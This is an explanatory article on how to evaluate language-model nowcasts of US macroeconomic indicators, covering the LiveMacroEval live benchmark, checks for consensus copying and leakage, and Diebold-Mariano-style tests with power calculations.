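The study shows that a chatbot without current data is a poor nowcaster, and that a backtest can hide this. Researchers have to give a language model the same news economists have to find out how well it forecasts with that information.

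### Four models with web search

Zhao and colleagues collected forecasts before the data were published for a benchmark called LiveMacroEval. It covers sixteen US indicators, including CPI and PCE inflation, GDP, unemployment, payroll employment, retail sales and four measures of housing activity. The main test covered official releases from December 1, 2025 to May 5, 2026. It used OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of the open model Qwen3, with 235 billion and 80 billion parameters.

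Every hour, a program sent each model two prompts, with the indicators split between them. The prompts gave the month to forecast, the exact definition and unit of each indicator, and the rough size of a plausible answer. Forecasting began in the last week of that month and stopped when the figure came out.

The main result is a score based on stock prices, which the researchers calculate in four steps.

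1. They take the surprise, meaning the released figure minus the Bloomberg consensus, and divide it by the standard deviation of past surprises for that indicator.
2. They estimate how surprises moved S&P 500 futures between 5 minutes before and 30 minutes after each release, using 2,163 release times from January 2010 to October 2025. A CPI figure one standard deviation above the consensus lowered stock prices by about 0.11 percent.
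3. They treat the model's last answer before a release as a prediction of the surprise, and convert it into a predicted stock return. The consensus always predicts no surprise and therefore a return of zero.
4. They add up the squared differences between predicted and actual returns, for the model and for the consensus, and calculate

score = (consensus total − model total) / (consensus total + model total)

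A model that exactly repeats the consensus scores 0, and a more accurate one scores above 0. GPT-5 scored +0.004, which means its total squared error was 0.8 percent lower than the consensus's. The researchers call this a tie. The benchmark also includes an ARIMA model, which forecasts each series from its own past values and does not update between releases.

The table shows this score beside two alternatives that the researchers also calculated.

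| Forecaster | Last answer before release | Average over the last five answers | Median answer on the previous day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.004 | −0.010 | −0.017 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.028 | −0.055 | −0.007 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.029 | −0.101 | −0.132 |
| ARIMA | −0.118 | −0.119 | −0.118 |
| Qwen3-80B | −0.122 | −0.124 | −0.168 |

GPT-5 stays close to the consensus in all three columns but is slightly ahead only in the first. Claude's result depends heavily on which answers are counted, and in the last column it falls behind the ARIMA model.

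The results also vary by type of indicator. GPT-5 scored +0.057 on production and output but −0.021 on housing, while Qwen3-235B scored +0.060 on housing but −0.001 on production. Zhao and colleagues suggest that frequent updates help in these categories, because related data such as mortgage applications come out between the monthly releases. On consumer demand and inflation, GPT-5 was level with the consensus at −0.003 and the other three models were clearly worse. CPI, retail sales and PCE inflation account for 87 percent of the average model's shortfall. On the labor market, every score was within 0.03 of zero.

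### What the stock-based score measures

Stock prices respond to much more than the released figure, so the score can reward a wrong forecast. Suppose a model predicts a CPI figure one standard deviation above the consensus, but the release matches the consensus exactly. Stocks then fall 0.20 percent for some other reason. The consensus predicted a return of zero, so its squared error is 0.20² = 0.040. The model predicted −0.11 percent, so its squared error is 0.09² = 0.008. The model therefore scores about +0.66 on this release, even though its inflation forecast was wrong.

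For the same reason, even a forecaster who knew every figure in advance would score far below the theoretical maximum of 1. Judging by the researchers' figures for a later test, in July and August 2026, the effects expected from the actual surprises were equivalent to only about 22 percent of the squared stock returns. If those effects were exactly right and everything else was unrelated noise, a forecaster with perfect knowledge of the releases would have scored about 0.13. Scores of a few hundredths are therefore more substantial than they look against a maximum of 1, but noise can also easily produce them.

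The score weights the indicators very unequally. CPI accounts for 33 percent of the weight and an index of manufacturing activity for 28 percent, while GDP accounts for 8 percent and unemployment for 0.6 percent. The estimated effect of an unemployment surprise on stock prices is smaller than its standard error. Scores near zero for the labor market are therefore weak evidence of how well the models forecast unemployment.

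The confidence intervals are also too narrow, because they don't account for how much the results might have differed in another five months. For the main score, the researchers vary the estimated effects of surprises on stocks but keep the live forecasts, releases and returns fixed. The intervals therefore show only how much the score depends on the historical estimates, and the tie with the consensus is less certain than the published interval suggests.

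### Ordinary forecast errors

Zhao and colleagues prefer the stock-based score partly because errors in different units can't meaningfully be added. In their data, five series measured in thousands of jobs or homes make up more than 99.99 percent of the total squared error. This is a good argument against a single total, but a separate relative MSE for each indicator would avoid the problem. The study doesn't report these for the full test, though it plots squared errors for the February and March figures and describes several individual forecasts.

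The consensus forecast was within 0.1 percentage points of actual CPI inflation in four of five months and exactly right on PCE inflation in four of five, which left little room for a model to do better.

March 2026 was a harder month to forecast because gasoline prices rose by 21.2 percent. Gasoline makes up about 2.9 percent of the CPI, so the increase alone added roughly 0.6 points to inflation. On April 10, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported an annual rate of 3.3 percent.

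| Model | Median answer, April 2 to 7 | Last answer before the release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.50 | 3.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.65 | 3.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.10 | 3.20 |
| Qwen3-80B | 2.65 | 2.70 |

March gasoline prices were public by the first week of April, but three of the four models' inflation forecasts were still too low by about 0.7 points or more. GPT-5's forecasts jumped to around 3 percent on April 8, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to a report on gasoline stocks and the minutes of a Fed meeting, both published that day. Both pointed to higher inflation, but neither added much to what March gasoline prices already showed. GPT-5 may instead have found an economist's preview of the CPI release, but the researchers can't tell because they didn't record what the models searched for.

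Other errors suggest that the models sometimes failed to look up basic facts. Qwen3-235B kept its unemployment nowcast at 3.9 percent for two months while the published rate was 4.3 to 4.4 percent. Claude predicted GDP growth of 4.24 percent for the fourth quarter of 2025, when the consensus was 2.8 percent and the first release was 1.4 percent. All four models also missed a jump in retail sales in March, predicting growth of 0.4 to 0.6 percent when the consensus was 1.4 percent and the actual figure was 1.7 percent.

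The models did better on payroll employment, where all four had smaller errors than the consensus in the February and March data. They also beat the consensus on producer prices and on an index of services activity shortly before release. Two months are too few to say whether this would last.

### Betting on the releases

The second measure in LiveMacroEval is the return on simulated bets at Polymarket, a prediction market like Kalshi. Each contract pays one dollar if the released figure falls within a given range. Every hour, the simulation bets one dollar on the range that contains the model's latest forecast. At a price of 11 cents, a dollar buys about nine contracts, which pay about nine dollars in total if the range is right and nothing if it is wrong.

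Betting returns reward a forecaster for being right before the market is, which ordinary forecast errors don't measure. In bets on CPI inflation for February and March, the Cleveland Fed's nowcast earned 91.5 percent and the Bloomberg consensus earned 44 percent. The two Qwen models earned 11 and 1 percent, while GPT-5 lost 40 percent and Claude lost 72 percent. Each result combines 375 hourly bets, but only two CPI releases determined their outcomes.

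GPT-5's betting return was negative even though CPI contributed positively to its stock-based score. The two results differ because the stock-based score uses only the last answer before each release, while the betting return uses every hourly answer, and GPT-5's CPI answers kept switching between ranges.

All four models made money betting on GDP growth in the first quarter of 2026, and three of them beat the Atlanta Fed's GDPNow. The winning range was 2.0 to 2.5 percent, and BEA's first release was exactly 2.0 percent. If BEA had published 1.9 percent, every bet on that range would have lost, so the result of GPT-5's 1,423 hourly bets depended on a difference of 0.1 percentage points in one figure.

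The unemployment results show another weakness of the betting score. A bet on the wrong range loses the whole stake, however small the miss. The Bloomberg consensus was close to the actual rate in both months and Qwen3-235B was off by 0.4 to 0.5 points, yet both lost 100 percent of their stakes. Claude had the highest return on this indicator. The score is useful for checking whether a model reacts faster than a market, but it measures average accuracy poorly.

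### Whether the models copied the consensus

Any model with web search could match the economists by finding their forecast and repeating it. Zhao and colleagues argue that the models could not have done this with the Bloomberg consensus because only paying subscribers can see it. But free websites publish similar figures, and in their later test the researchers took the Bloomberg consensus from the free economic calendar on Investing.com. Their prompt also told the models to look for expert consensus.

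They ran three checks for copying.

- They measured the gap between each model's last answer and the consensus, in standard deviations of past surprises. The median gap was 0.42, and gaps didn't shrink as the release approached.
- They compared daily changes in the models' CPI and GDP answers with daily changes in the consensus and in Fed nowcasts. The correlations were mostly small, and half of them were negative.
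- They checked whether GPT-5's largest revisions came within a day of an update to a Fed nowcast. They did not.

These checks make simple copying very unlikely, but they are less likely to detect a model that gives the consensus some weight in its answer. If a model's own estimate were as accurate as the consensus, and the two had unrelated, normally distributed errors, the median gap between them would be about 0.95 standard deviations. If the model answered with the average of the two, the gap would halve to about 0.48, which is close to the actual figure, and it wouldn't shrink over time. Shared data could also bring the model and the consensus this close without any copying.

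The correlations of daily changes have a similar limitation. The consensus changes little from day to day, while the models' answers vary partly at random. This randomness could hide the influence of the consensus on the level of the answers.

GPT-5's explanations offer some further evidence on whether it copies the consensus. In 7,078 explanations from the summer of 2026, 62 percent of the citations were to official statistical sources, and only about 5 percent were to Trading Economics and Investing.com, which publish consensus forecasts. But GPT-5 may cite a source that didn't influence its forecast, as the results for GPT-4 Turbo showed, and it would need to see the consensus only once to copy it.

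It is fair for a model to use the consensus, since professional forecasters read each other's work too. But a program that looked up the consensus and repeated it would also have tied, so a test with web search has to measure whether the model adds anything to the forecasts it could find.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examines this question using ForecastBench, which shows forecasters the current prediction-market price for many of its questions. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate after correction for the number of tests. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 68.1 with the price in the prompt and 51.5 without it, on an index where higher is better. Submitting the price itself would have scored 70.9. The same comparison is easy to add to a macroeconomic test.

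### A team of agents

In July and August 2026, Zhao and colleagues compared three ways of using Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first was the plain prompt from the main test, and the second added a financial-analysis tool. In the third, one copy of the model coordinated two others: a researcher that estimated every indicator, and a verifier that estimated each one again. The coordinator then reconciled the two sets of estimates. A run took about fifteen minutes and used 173 web searches on average.

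The second score in the table replaces actual stock returns with the returns that the released surprises should have caused, according to the historical estimates. This removes noise from other news, so it measures forecasting better, although it keeps the unequal weights.

| Forecaster | Score based on actual returns | Score based on surprises |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, plain prompt | −0.080 | −0.404 |
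| Claude with financial tool | −0.055 | −0.297 |
| Claude, team of agents | +0.020 | +0.019 |
| GPT-5 with web search | −0.118 | −0.267 |
| ARIMA | −0.611 | −0.853 |

The team's advantage over the plain prompt was significant on the surprise-based score but not on the original one. Much of the advantage came from staying closer to the consensus. The team's answers differed from it by an average of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.97 for the plain prompt, so wrong answers lowered the team's score much less. The team scored only slightly better than zero, the score for repeating the consensus.

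GPT-5, which had tied with the consensus in the main test, was clearly behind it a few months later on the same kind of score. One month of releases is too little to show that the model had become worse, but the earlier tie may have been partly luck.

### Economic questions in ForecastBench

ForecastBench collects probabilities instead of predicted values. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. A program generates the other half, the dataset questions, from regularly updated data. The data include economic series from DBnomics and FRED (the St. Louis Fed's database), stock prices, records of armed conflicts and Wikipedia statistics.

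The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI systems matched superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, on the dataset questions in May 2026. By July, 17 AI submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only these questions. The institute notes that language models may have an advantage on them, because they require looking up a lot of data and calculating how often similar changes happened in the past.

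The result is good evidence that AI systems can forecast data series live, but it doesn't compare them with professional economists. The institute's post gives no separate results for inflation, unemployment or interest rates. The human forecasts also all come from a single round in July 2024, so the institute has to adjust statistically for differences in question difficulty. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. It also planned questions that ask for a range of possible values, which would be closer to an economic forecast.

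For interest rates, the closest comparison is a Financial Times test of an AI system, market prices and superforecasters on the Fed's decisions since November 2024. It was a backtest with controls for the training cut-off, not a live test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that the AI system was about as accurate as the market and, according to the system's explanations, relied heavily on market-based estimates. Good Judgment also says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, but it sells their forecasts and gives few figures. If an AI system can read market prices, matching them is weak evidence that it can forecast on its own, as is matching a consensus it could look up.

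### How to run a live test

Most of the weaknesses in these studies are avoidable. The plan below uses the example of the November 2026 CPI, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics is due to release at 8:30 a.m. Eastern time on December 10.

1. Before collecting any forecasts, the researchers register a plan with a service that dates it and prevents later changes. The plan specifies the exact figure to forecast, the models, the benchmarks, the measure of error and the end date. It also says which answers count, for example the median of 20 answers collected at noon on the day before the release. In LiveMacroEval, a change from the last answer to the previous day's median put a different model in first place.
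2. They fix the full text of the prompt, including any examples. A realistic number in an example can influence the answers, so a placeholder such as "X.X%" is safer. If they have to change the prompt later, they treat the new version as a separate forecaster and run both for a while.
3. At noon on December 9, they collect the model's answers and save the consensus and the Cleveland Fed's nowcast at the same time. Asking every hour is useful for studying how a model reacts to news, but it doesn't add outcomes.
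4. They store every answer with the time, the settings and the exact model version, including refusals and failed requests. Before 8:30 the next morning they publish the file, or a digital fingerprint of it that would no longer match if anyone changed the file.
5. They score all the registered forecasts against the first release, including those from models that did badly.

When a model can search the web, the researchers also need to permanently save each query and the text of every page the model opened, because web pages change and no one can repeat the search later. The server logs for the team of agents in LiveMacroEval lasted only seven days, and only an extract that the researchers saved survives.

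Running several versions of the same model on the same day would show where its accuracy comes from. One version could have no search, another could receive only the latest official data, a third could search freely, and a fourth could search with consensus forecasts and market prices blocked. The comparison should also include a program that repeats the consensus. Some blocked information will still get through, since news articles often mention what economists expect, but the saved pages would show how often this happened.

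Model retirements are a bigger problem for long tests. Companies replace models within a year or two, and sometimes update them automatically under the same name. Researchers should request a fixed, dated version where the company offers one, and record which version produced each forecast. When a model is about to be retired, they can run its successor alongside it for several months, but they shouldn't treat the two records as one forecaster's. Open models such as Qwen3 avoid the problem because researchers can keep a copy of the parameters.

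A forecast can still be scored after the model that made it is retired. For example, a forecast recorded in December 2026 for inflation in December 2027 can be scored in January 2028. Alam and colleagues put all of their live prompts and ChatGPT's answers on a public website, so other researchers can rescore the forecasts with the longest horizons or compare them with a different benchmark.

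## Statistical tests for comparing two forecasters

A live test produces two sets of forecasts and one set of outcomes. To compare the forecasters, researchers choose how heavily to penalize each error, then estimate how large a gap in average penalties could arise by chance. For the second step, economists usually use a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. With only a few dozen outcomes, the original test too often finds differences that aren't real, so later researchers have corrected it in several ways.

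### Choosing a loss function

A loss function assigns a penalty to each forecast error. The most common choices are squared error, absolute error (the size of the error, ignoring its sign) and directional error, which is 1 if the forecast got the direction of change wrong and 0 otherwise.

Squared error suits inflation forecasts if one miss of 4 points does more harm than four misses of 1 point, and most central bankers would probably agree that it does. It treats forecasts that are too high and too low alike. Clark and McCracken (2011), in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, also list an asymmetric alternative, linex loss, defined as e^(αu) − αu − 1, where u is the actual value minus the forecast. With α = 1, a forecast that is one point too low has a loss of 0.72, and one that is a point too high has a loss of 0.37.

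The unemployment rate barely moves in most months but jumps in a recession, so a single month can decide a comparison of squared errors. Missing the jump of April 2020 by 10 percentage points would add as much squared error as 10,000 misses of 0.1 points, but only as much absolute error as 100 such misses. Absolute error is therefore a useful second measure for unemployment. Directional error works less well, because the published rate often doesn't change and researchers need a rule for those months.

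The Fed usually moves its policy rate in quarter-point steps, and in this setting the choice of loss function can determine which forecaster scores better. In the earlier futures example, the rate was 3.60 percent and investors put the probability of a cut to 3.35 percent at 56 percent. Suppose one forecaster reports the probability-weighted average of the two possible outcomes, 3.46 percent, and another reports the more likely outcome, 3.35 percent.

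| Expected loss | Forecast of 3.46 | Forecast of 3.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.015 | 0.028 |
| Absolute error | 0.123 | 0.110 |
| Wrong decision, after rounding to the nearest possible rate | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Both forecasters hold the same beliefs, but the first has the lower squared error, the second has the lower absolute error, and they tie on predicting the decision. The decision is the natural thing to score for a single meeting. Squared or absolute error makes better use of the information when the forecast is for a year ahead and the rate could be at any of several levels.

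Researchers should choose the loss function before they see the results. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) compared the Bank of England's forecasts with two simple benchmarks and found significant differences more often with absolute loss. A researcher who chose afterwards could pick whichever loss function gave the preferred answer.

### From the average difference to a test statistic

Let d be the loss differential for one outcome, the benchmark's loss minus the model's, so a positive d favors the model. Let d̄ be the average of d over n outcomes. The null hypothesis of the Diebold-Mariano test is that the expected value of d is zero, and the test compares d̄ with how much it would vary by chance.

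If the loss differentials were independent, the variance of d̄ would be γ₀/n, where γ₀ is the variance of d. But neighboring values are often related. Write γ₁ for the covariance between one loss differential and the next, γ₂ for the covariance between values two periods apart, and so on. In a long sample, the variance of d̄ is approximately ω²/n, with

ω² = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + γ₃ + …)

Economists call ω² the long-run variance. The Diebold–Mariano statistic is the average divided by its estimated standard error:

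DM = d̄ / √(ω̂² / n)

If the null hypothesis is true, the test statistic follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5 percent level.

The calculation requires only the losses, not information about how the forecasts were produced. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) notes that the test is valid for forecasts from unknown models, such as survey answers, and for the same reason it suits a chatbot. The two forecasters' errors may be correlated with each other and need not be normally distributed. But the test assumes that d behaves in a reasonably stable way over time, which is doubtful for a sample that runs from the calm of 2019 through the pandemic and the inflation surge.

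### Overlapping errors

Suppose that every quarter a forecaster predicts inflation over the next four quarters. Successive forecasts share three quarters, so a surprise in any of them affects both errors. If quarterly surprises are independent and equally variable, the correlation between errors is 3/4 for forecasts made one quarter apart, 1/2 for two quarters, 1/4 for three, and zero for four or more.

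With normally distributed surprises and the same overlap for both forecasters, the correlations between squared-error loss differentials are the squares of these numbers, 9/16, 4/16 and 1/16. The long-run variance is then

ω² = γ₀ × [1 + 2(9/16 + 4/16 + 1/16)] = 2.75γ₀

Ignoring the overlap inflates the statistic by a factor of about 1.66 (the square root of 2.75), so a seemingly significant 2.5 should have been about 1.5.

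The errors of good h-step-ahead forecasts generally overlap with those of the next h − 1 forecasts. Diebold and Mariano therefore estimated ω² by adding the first h − 1 covariances at full weight and ignoring the rest. A forecast for the current quarter counts as one step ahead, because that quarter's figure comes out before the next forecast is made.

The long-run variance estimate is unreliable in short samples and can be negative, which makes the test statistic impossible to calculate. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) simulated forecasts six steps ahead in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*. The estimate was negative about 20 percent of the time with 16 outcomes and more than 40 percent of the time with eight.

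### The small-sample correction

Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, made two changes to the test. They multiplied the statistic by

√[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n]

and compared the result with Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which requires a larger value for significance than the normal distribution does.

As an invented example, suppose that a model and the SPF each make 12 quarterly forecasts one step ahead. The mean loss differential is 0.10 in the model's favor, and the standard deviation is 0.40 (dividing by 12, not 11). At one step there is no overlap to allow for, so

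DM = 0.10 / (0.40 / √12) = 0.87

The correction factor is √(11/12), or 0.957, which lowers the statistic to 0.83. The critical value for 11 degrees of freedom is 2.20, so the difference is far from significant. If the two forecasters were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear more than 40 percent of the time. With the same standard deviation, the mean would have to be about 0.27 to be significant.

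Many records would produce these figures. For example, the model could win one quarter by 1.43 and lose each of the other 11 by 0.02. One large win can't make the corrected one-step statistic significant by itself. If the model ties with the benchmark in every other quarter, the statistic is exactly 1, however large the win, because the win raises the mean and the standard deviation in the same proportion.

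The correction can be severe at long horizons. For 14 monthly forecasts made twelve steps ahead, the factor is 0.17. Nearly all of these forecasts overlap, so the sample contains little more than one independent observation.

### Coroneo and Iacone's version

The correction handles short samples, but it assumes that loss differentials h or more periods apart are unrelated. Real forecasters often repeat a mistake for several quarters. In *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, Coroneo and Iacone (2020) simulated errors that were strongly related from one period to the next. Even with 120 forecasts, a test that ignored this found a false difference 13 percent of the time instead of the intended 5 percent.

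Their remedy includes more covariances but gives less weight to those further apart:

ω̂² = γ̂₀ + 2 × Σ (1 − j/M) γ̂ⱼ, for j = 1 to M − 1

They set M to the square root of n, rounded down. Because the weights decline in this way, the estimate can't be negative. But it is noisy, and the usual critical value of 1.96 takes no account of the noise. Coroneo and Iacone therefore use a critical value that rises with b, the ratio of M to n:

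critical value = 1.96 + 2.97b + 0.42b² − 0.53b³

For 12 quarters, M is 3, b is 0.25 and the critical value is 2.72. (They also propose a second version, which estimates the long-run variance from the cycles in d and compares the statistic with a t distribution with few degrees of freedom.)

A simplified version of PaLM's record shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model beats the SPF by one unit of loss in each of the four survey rounds of 2021 and ties in the other 13 rounds, and treat the forecasts as one step ahead. The mean of d is 4/17, or 0.235, and its variance is 0.180. The Diebold–Mariano statistic is 2.29, and the small-sample correction lowers it to 2.22, still above the critical value of 2.12. But the four wins are consecutive. With M = 4, the long-run variance is 0.409, the statistic falls to 1.52 and the critical value rises to 2.67. The difference is no longer significant,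 which seems right when all the evidence comes from one year.

Coroneo and Iacone used their test to check whether the SPF median is more accurate than a forecast of no change. The table shows their statistics for the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016, with inflation measured by the GDP price index. Positive values favor the SPF. The critical values are 1.96 for the ordinary test and 2.41 for theirs.

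| Variable | Current quarter, ordinary | Current quarter, small-sample | Four quarters ahead, ordinary | Four quarters ahead, small-sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | 2.79 | 2.19 | 1.12 | 1.10 |
| Inflation | 3.66 | 2.75 | 3.13 | 2.31 |
| Unemployment | 2.83 | 1.81 | 2.19 | 2.42 |
| 3-month Treasury bill rate | 1.68 | 1.33 | −0.47 | −0.46 |

The professionals are significantly better in five of the eight cases on the ordinary test and in two on the small-sample test. The two tests differ most on the unemployment nowcast. A no-change forecast of unemployment is too low quarter after quarter in a recession, so the loss differentials had a correlation of 0.67 from one quarter to the next, but the ordinary one-step test treats them as independent. In 44 rounds of the ECB SPF for the euro area, the professionals had no significant advantage over a no-change forecast for growth or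 inflation at the 5 percent level on the small-sample test.

Over the full 30 years, the small-sample test found the SPF significantly better at forecasting all four variables in the current quarter, so the professionals do have some skill. But ten years of data are often not enough to distinguish their forecasts from those of a simple rule, so a year or two is unlikely to be enough to distinguish a language model's forecasts from theirs.

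*ForeComp* (Shin and Schor, 2026) provides free software that runs the main versions of the test side by side, so researchers can check whether a result depends on the number of covariances. For the SPF's output nowcasts over the same ten years, two versions gave nearly identical statistics of 2.24 and 2.26, but only the first was significant. The first was compared with the normal critical value, and the second with the small-sample critical value of 2.64. When the versions disagree, Shin and Schor recommend trusting the small-sample ones.

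Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse give slightly different advice, recommending the 1997 correction for forecasts one step ahead, where it detects real differences more often, and Coroneo and Iacone's second version for longer horizons. However, their simulated one-step errors were independent over time, and errors in real forecasts may not be, as with the unemployment nowcasts. It is safer to report both tests and treat a result as firm only if they agree.

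### Comparing forecasts and comparing models

Many economists use these tests to choose between models rather than forecasts, which is a different problem. Diebold (2015), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, objected that the Diebold-Mariano test was never intended for this, and that full-sample methods compare models more simply and convincingly. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) replied that an important reason for testing on later data is to guard against data mining, which means trying many specifications until one happens to fit.

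The difficulty with models is that researchers have to estimate their coefficients. Suppose that a regression uses a predictor x, and that its estimated coefficient is too high by δ. If e is the error that the regression would make with the right coefficient, the squared error is

(e − δx)² = e² − 2δxe + δ²x²

The two extra terms come from the estimation. Kenneth West showed in 1996 how to include their effect in the variance of d̄, so that the test compares the models as they would be with perfectly estimated coefficients. According to Clark and McCracken, the adjustment is unnecessary when the test period is short relative to the estimation period, which is common. It is also unnecessary in another common case, when researchers fit two separate models by least squares and judge them by squared error, because least squares makes the product xe average to zero.

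West's method fails when one model contains the other. For example, Arunkumar and colleagues compared a regression for GDP growth with the same regression plus scores from Fed documents. If the scores are useless, their true coefficients are zero and the two models are identical. With perfect estimates, the loss differential and its variance would then both be zero. Clark and McCracken worked out the correct distribution for this case in 2001, which is not normal.

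Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, a working paper that became a 2007 article, proposed a simpler solution. If the extra predictors are useless, the larger model's forecast f₂ is the smaller model's forecast f₁ plus noise, and the noise raises its expected squared error by the average of (f₁ − f₂)². Adding this amount back gives an adjusted loss differential:

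adjusted d = e₁² − e₂² + (f₁ − f₂)²

A significantly positive average is evidence that the extra predictors contain some information. It doesn't show that anyone should use them, because the larger model can pass this test and still have the higher MSE.

*Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (Giacomini and White, 2006) instead compares forecasting methods as people use them, including their estimation errors. The ordinary statistic is then valid even if one model contains the other, provided researchers estimate each model on a window of fixed length, such as the latest ten years, rather than on a sample that grows over time.

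### What applies to a prompted model

A researcher who prompts ChatGPT for an inflation forecast estimates no parameters and takes the forecasts as given, like survey answers. Diebold and Mariano designed their test for this case. The corrections for overlap, short samples and persistent errors all apply, but West's extra terms do not, because the researcher has no estimation sample and cannot calculate how the forecast depends on the model's billions of parameters.

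Clark and West's adjustment would seriously distort the comparison here. If the SPF forecasts 3 percent, the model forecasts 5 percent and inflation turns out to be 3 percent, the unadjusted d is 0 − 4 = −4, a clear loss for the model. The adjustment adds (3 − 5)² = 4, which brings d to 0, so the model appears to have tied with a perfect forecast. The adjustment makes sense only when researchers know that the difference between the forecasts comes from estimating useless coefficients.

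The methods for estimated models become relevant again when researchers put the language model's output into a regression or use past errors to correct its bias, because both involve estimating coefficients. The same is true when the benchmark is an autoregression. West's terms still drop out if the researchers fit the autoregression by least squares and score it by squared error, but generally not if they score it by absolute error.

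Adjusting a prompt until the forecasts look good is also a kind of estimation, and none of these methods accounts for it. This is another reason to finalize the prompt before the test period begins.

Nor can any test repair leaked forecasts. Suppose that a model only repeats the consensus, except that memory moves each answer a fraction λ of the way toward the outcome, as in the earlier calculation for PaLM. If e is the consensus error, then

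d = [1 − (1 − λ)²] e²

The model beats the consensus every time. The term in square brackets is the same for every outcome, so it cancels when the mean is divided by its standard error, and the statistic doesn't depend on λ. With normally distributed, independent errors, the corrected statistic is about 2.3 after 12 quarters and 4.4 after 40. Even a leak that closes 1 percent of the gap would probably make the model look significantly more accurate than the consensus, and more data would make the false result more convincing.

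### Testing whether the winner depends on conditions

Two forecasters can be equally accurate on average even if each is more accurate in different circumstances. A conditional test checks for such differences by relating the loss differential to information known at the forecast origin.

Suppose that a test covers 40 one-step forecasts, and that the latest annual inflation rate was above 4 percent for 10 of them. The model wins by an average of 0.60 in those 10 quarters and loses by an average of 0.20 in the other 30. The overall mean is (10 × 0.60 − 30 × 0.20) / 40 = 0, so the Diebold–Mariano statistic is zero as well. Giacomini and White's test checks whether the expected difference is zero in both groups. With two groups and no overlap, its statistic can be written as

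(quarters × squared mean of d) / (mean of d²), added over the two groups

If the standard deviation of d is 0.5 within each group, this gives

10 × 0.36 / 0.61 + 30 × 0.04 / 0.29 = 5.9 + 4.1 = 10.0

The critical value is 5.99, from a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, so the test detects a difference that does not show up in the overall average. Giacomini and White suggest using such a result to choose the forecaster for the next period. In this example, that would mean using the model when inflation is above 4 percent and the consensus otherwise.

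The groups must depend only on information available at the forecast origin. If researchers grouped quarters by the inflation that followed, a forecaster who habitually predicted high inflation would look skilled in the high group. This matters especially for PaLM because inflation was still low in early 2021, when some of its most successful forecasts began. The example also treats the 10 high-inflation quarters as independent, but in practice they would probably come from a single episode.

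*Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* raises a deeper objection, that the null hypothesis can't be true when researchers estimate the models on a rolling window, and is often false even when they estimate nothing. For squared error, the null hypothesis holds at a given date only if the two forecasts are identical or the best possible forecast lies exactly halfway between them. Two different forecasters will hardly ever meet that condition at every date. A conditional test is therefore more useful for finding when a model is more accurate, using one or two conditions chosen in advance, than for deciding whether two forecasters have exactly the same accuracy.

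### Predictable revisions

Data revisions complicate the variance of d̄ as well as the outcomes. Researchers usually estimate a regression on revised data but may score its forecasts against first releases. If e is the error against the revised figure and r is the revised figure minus the first release, the error against the first release is e − r. Least squares makes xe average to zero in the revised data, but x(e − r) averages to zero only if r is unrelated to x.

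When the predictor helps forecast the revision, the middle term in the earlier expansion no longer disappears, and errors in the estimated coefficients affect the variance even with least squares estimation and squared-error loss. Clark and McCracken extended West's formula to this case in *Tests of Equal Predictive Ability with Real-Time Data* (2009). Unpredictable revisions don't cause this problem, because they are unrelated to anything known when the forecast is made.

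A prompted model has no estimated coefficients, so it doesn't need the extra terms. But if researchers score forecasts against later figures, revisions can still make neighboring loss differentials correlated. BEA's September 2026 update, for example, raised estimated growth by 0.4 points for the first quarter and 0.7 points for the second. If a model's forecasts were half a point below the SPF's in both quarters, the update would have lowered the loss differential by 0.40 in the first quarter and 0.70 in the second.

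One decision by the agency would therefore have moved two observations in the same direction. The ordinary one-step test assumes the two are independent, so it may understate the variance. Coroneo and Iacone's version allows for this dependence, and scoring against first releases avoids it.

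## How many observations a verdict needs

A test can detect a difference between two forecasters only if the sample has enough outcomes. A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference, and researchers usually aim for 80 percent. Before a live test begins, they can estimate how many outcomes they will need to reach that power.

### A power calculation

Suppose that the consensus and a language model both make unbiased forecasts with normally distributed errors. Their RMSEs are s₁ and s₂, and the correlation between their errors is r. The loss differential for squared errors then has a mean of s₁² − s₂² and a variance of

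V = 2s₁⁴ + 2s₂⁴ − 4r²s₁²s₂²

If the outcomes are independent, a two-sided test at the 5 percent level has 80 percent power when the number of outcomes is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / (s₁² − s₂²)²

Here 0.84 is the extra distance needed for the statistic to pass the significance threshold of 1.96 four times out of five.

Suppose s₁ is 1, r is 0.9, and the model's RMSE is 5 percent lower, so s₂ is 0.95. The loss differential then has a mean of 0.0975 and a variance of 0.705, and n is about 580 outcomes, or 145 years of quarterly data. The table gives n for other cases.

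| Model's RMSE | r = 0 | r = 0.9 | r = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% lower | 3,000 | 580 | 130 |
| 10% lower | 720 | 150 | 44 |
| 20% lower | 170 | 45 | 22 |

A given gap in accuracy is much easier to detect when the two forecasts are similar, because most of the effect of shared shocks cancels out of the loss differential. In the top row, the differential's variance is 3.63 when the errors are unrelated and 0.16 when their correlation is 0.98. But forecasts this similar will often differ little in accuracy too, and a smaller gap is harder to detect.

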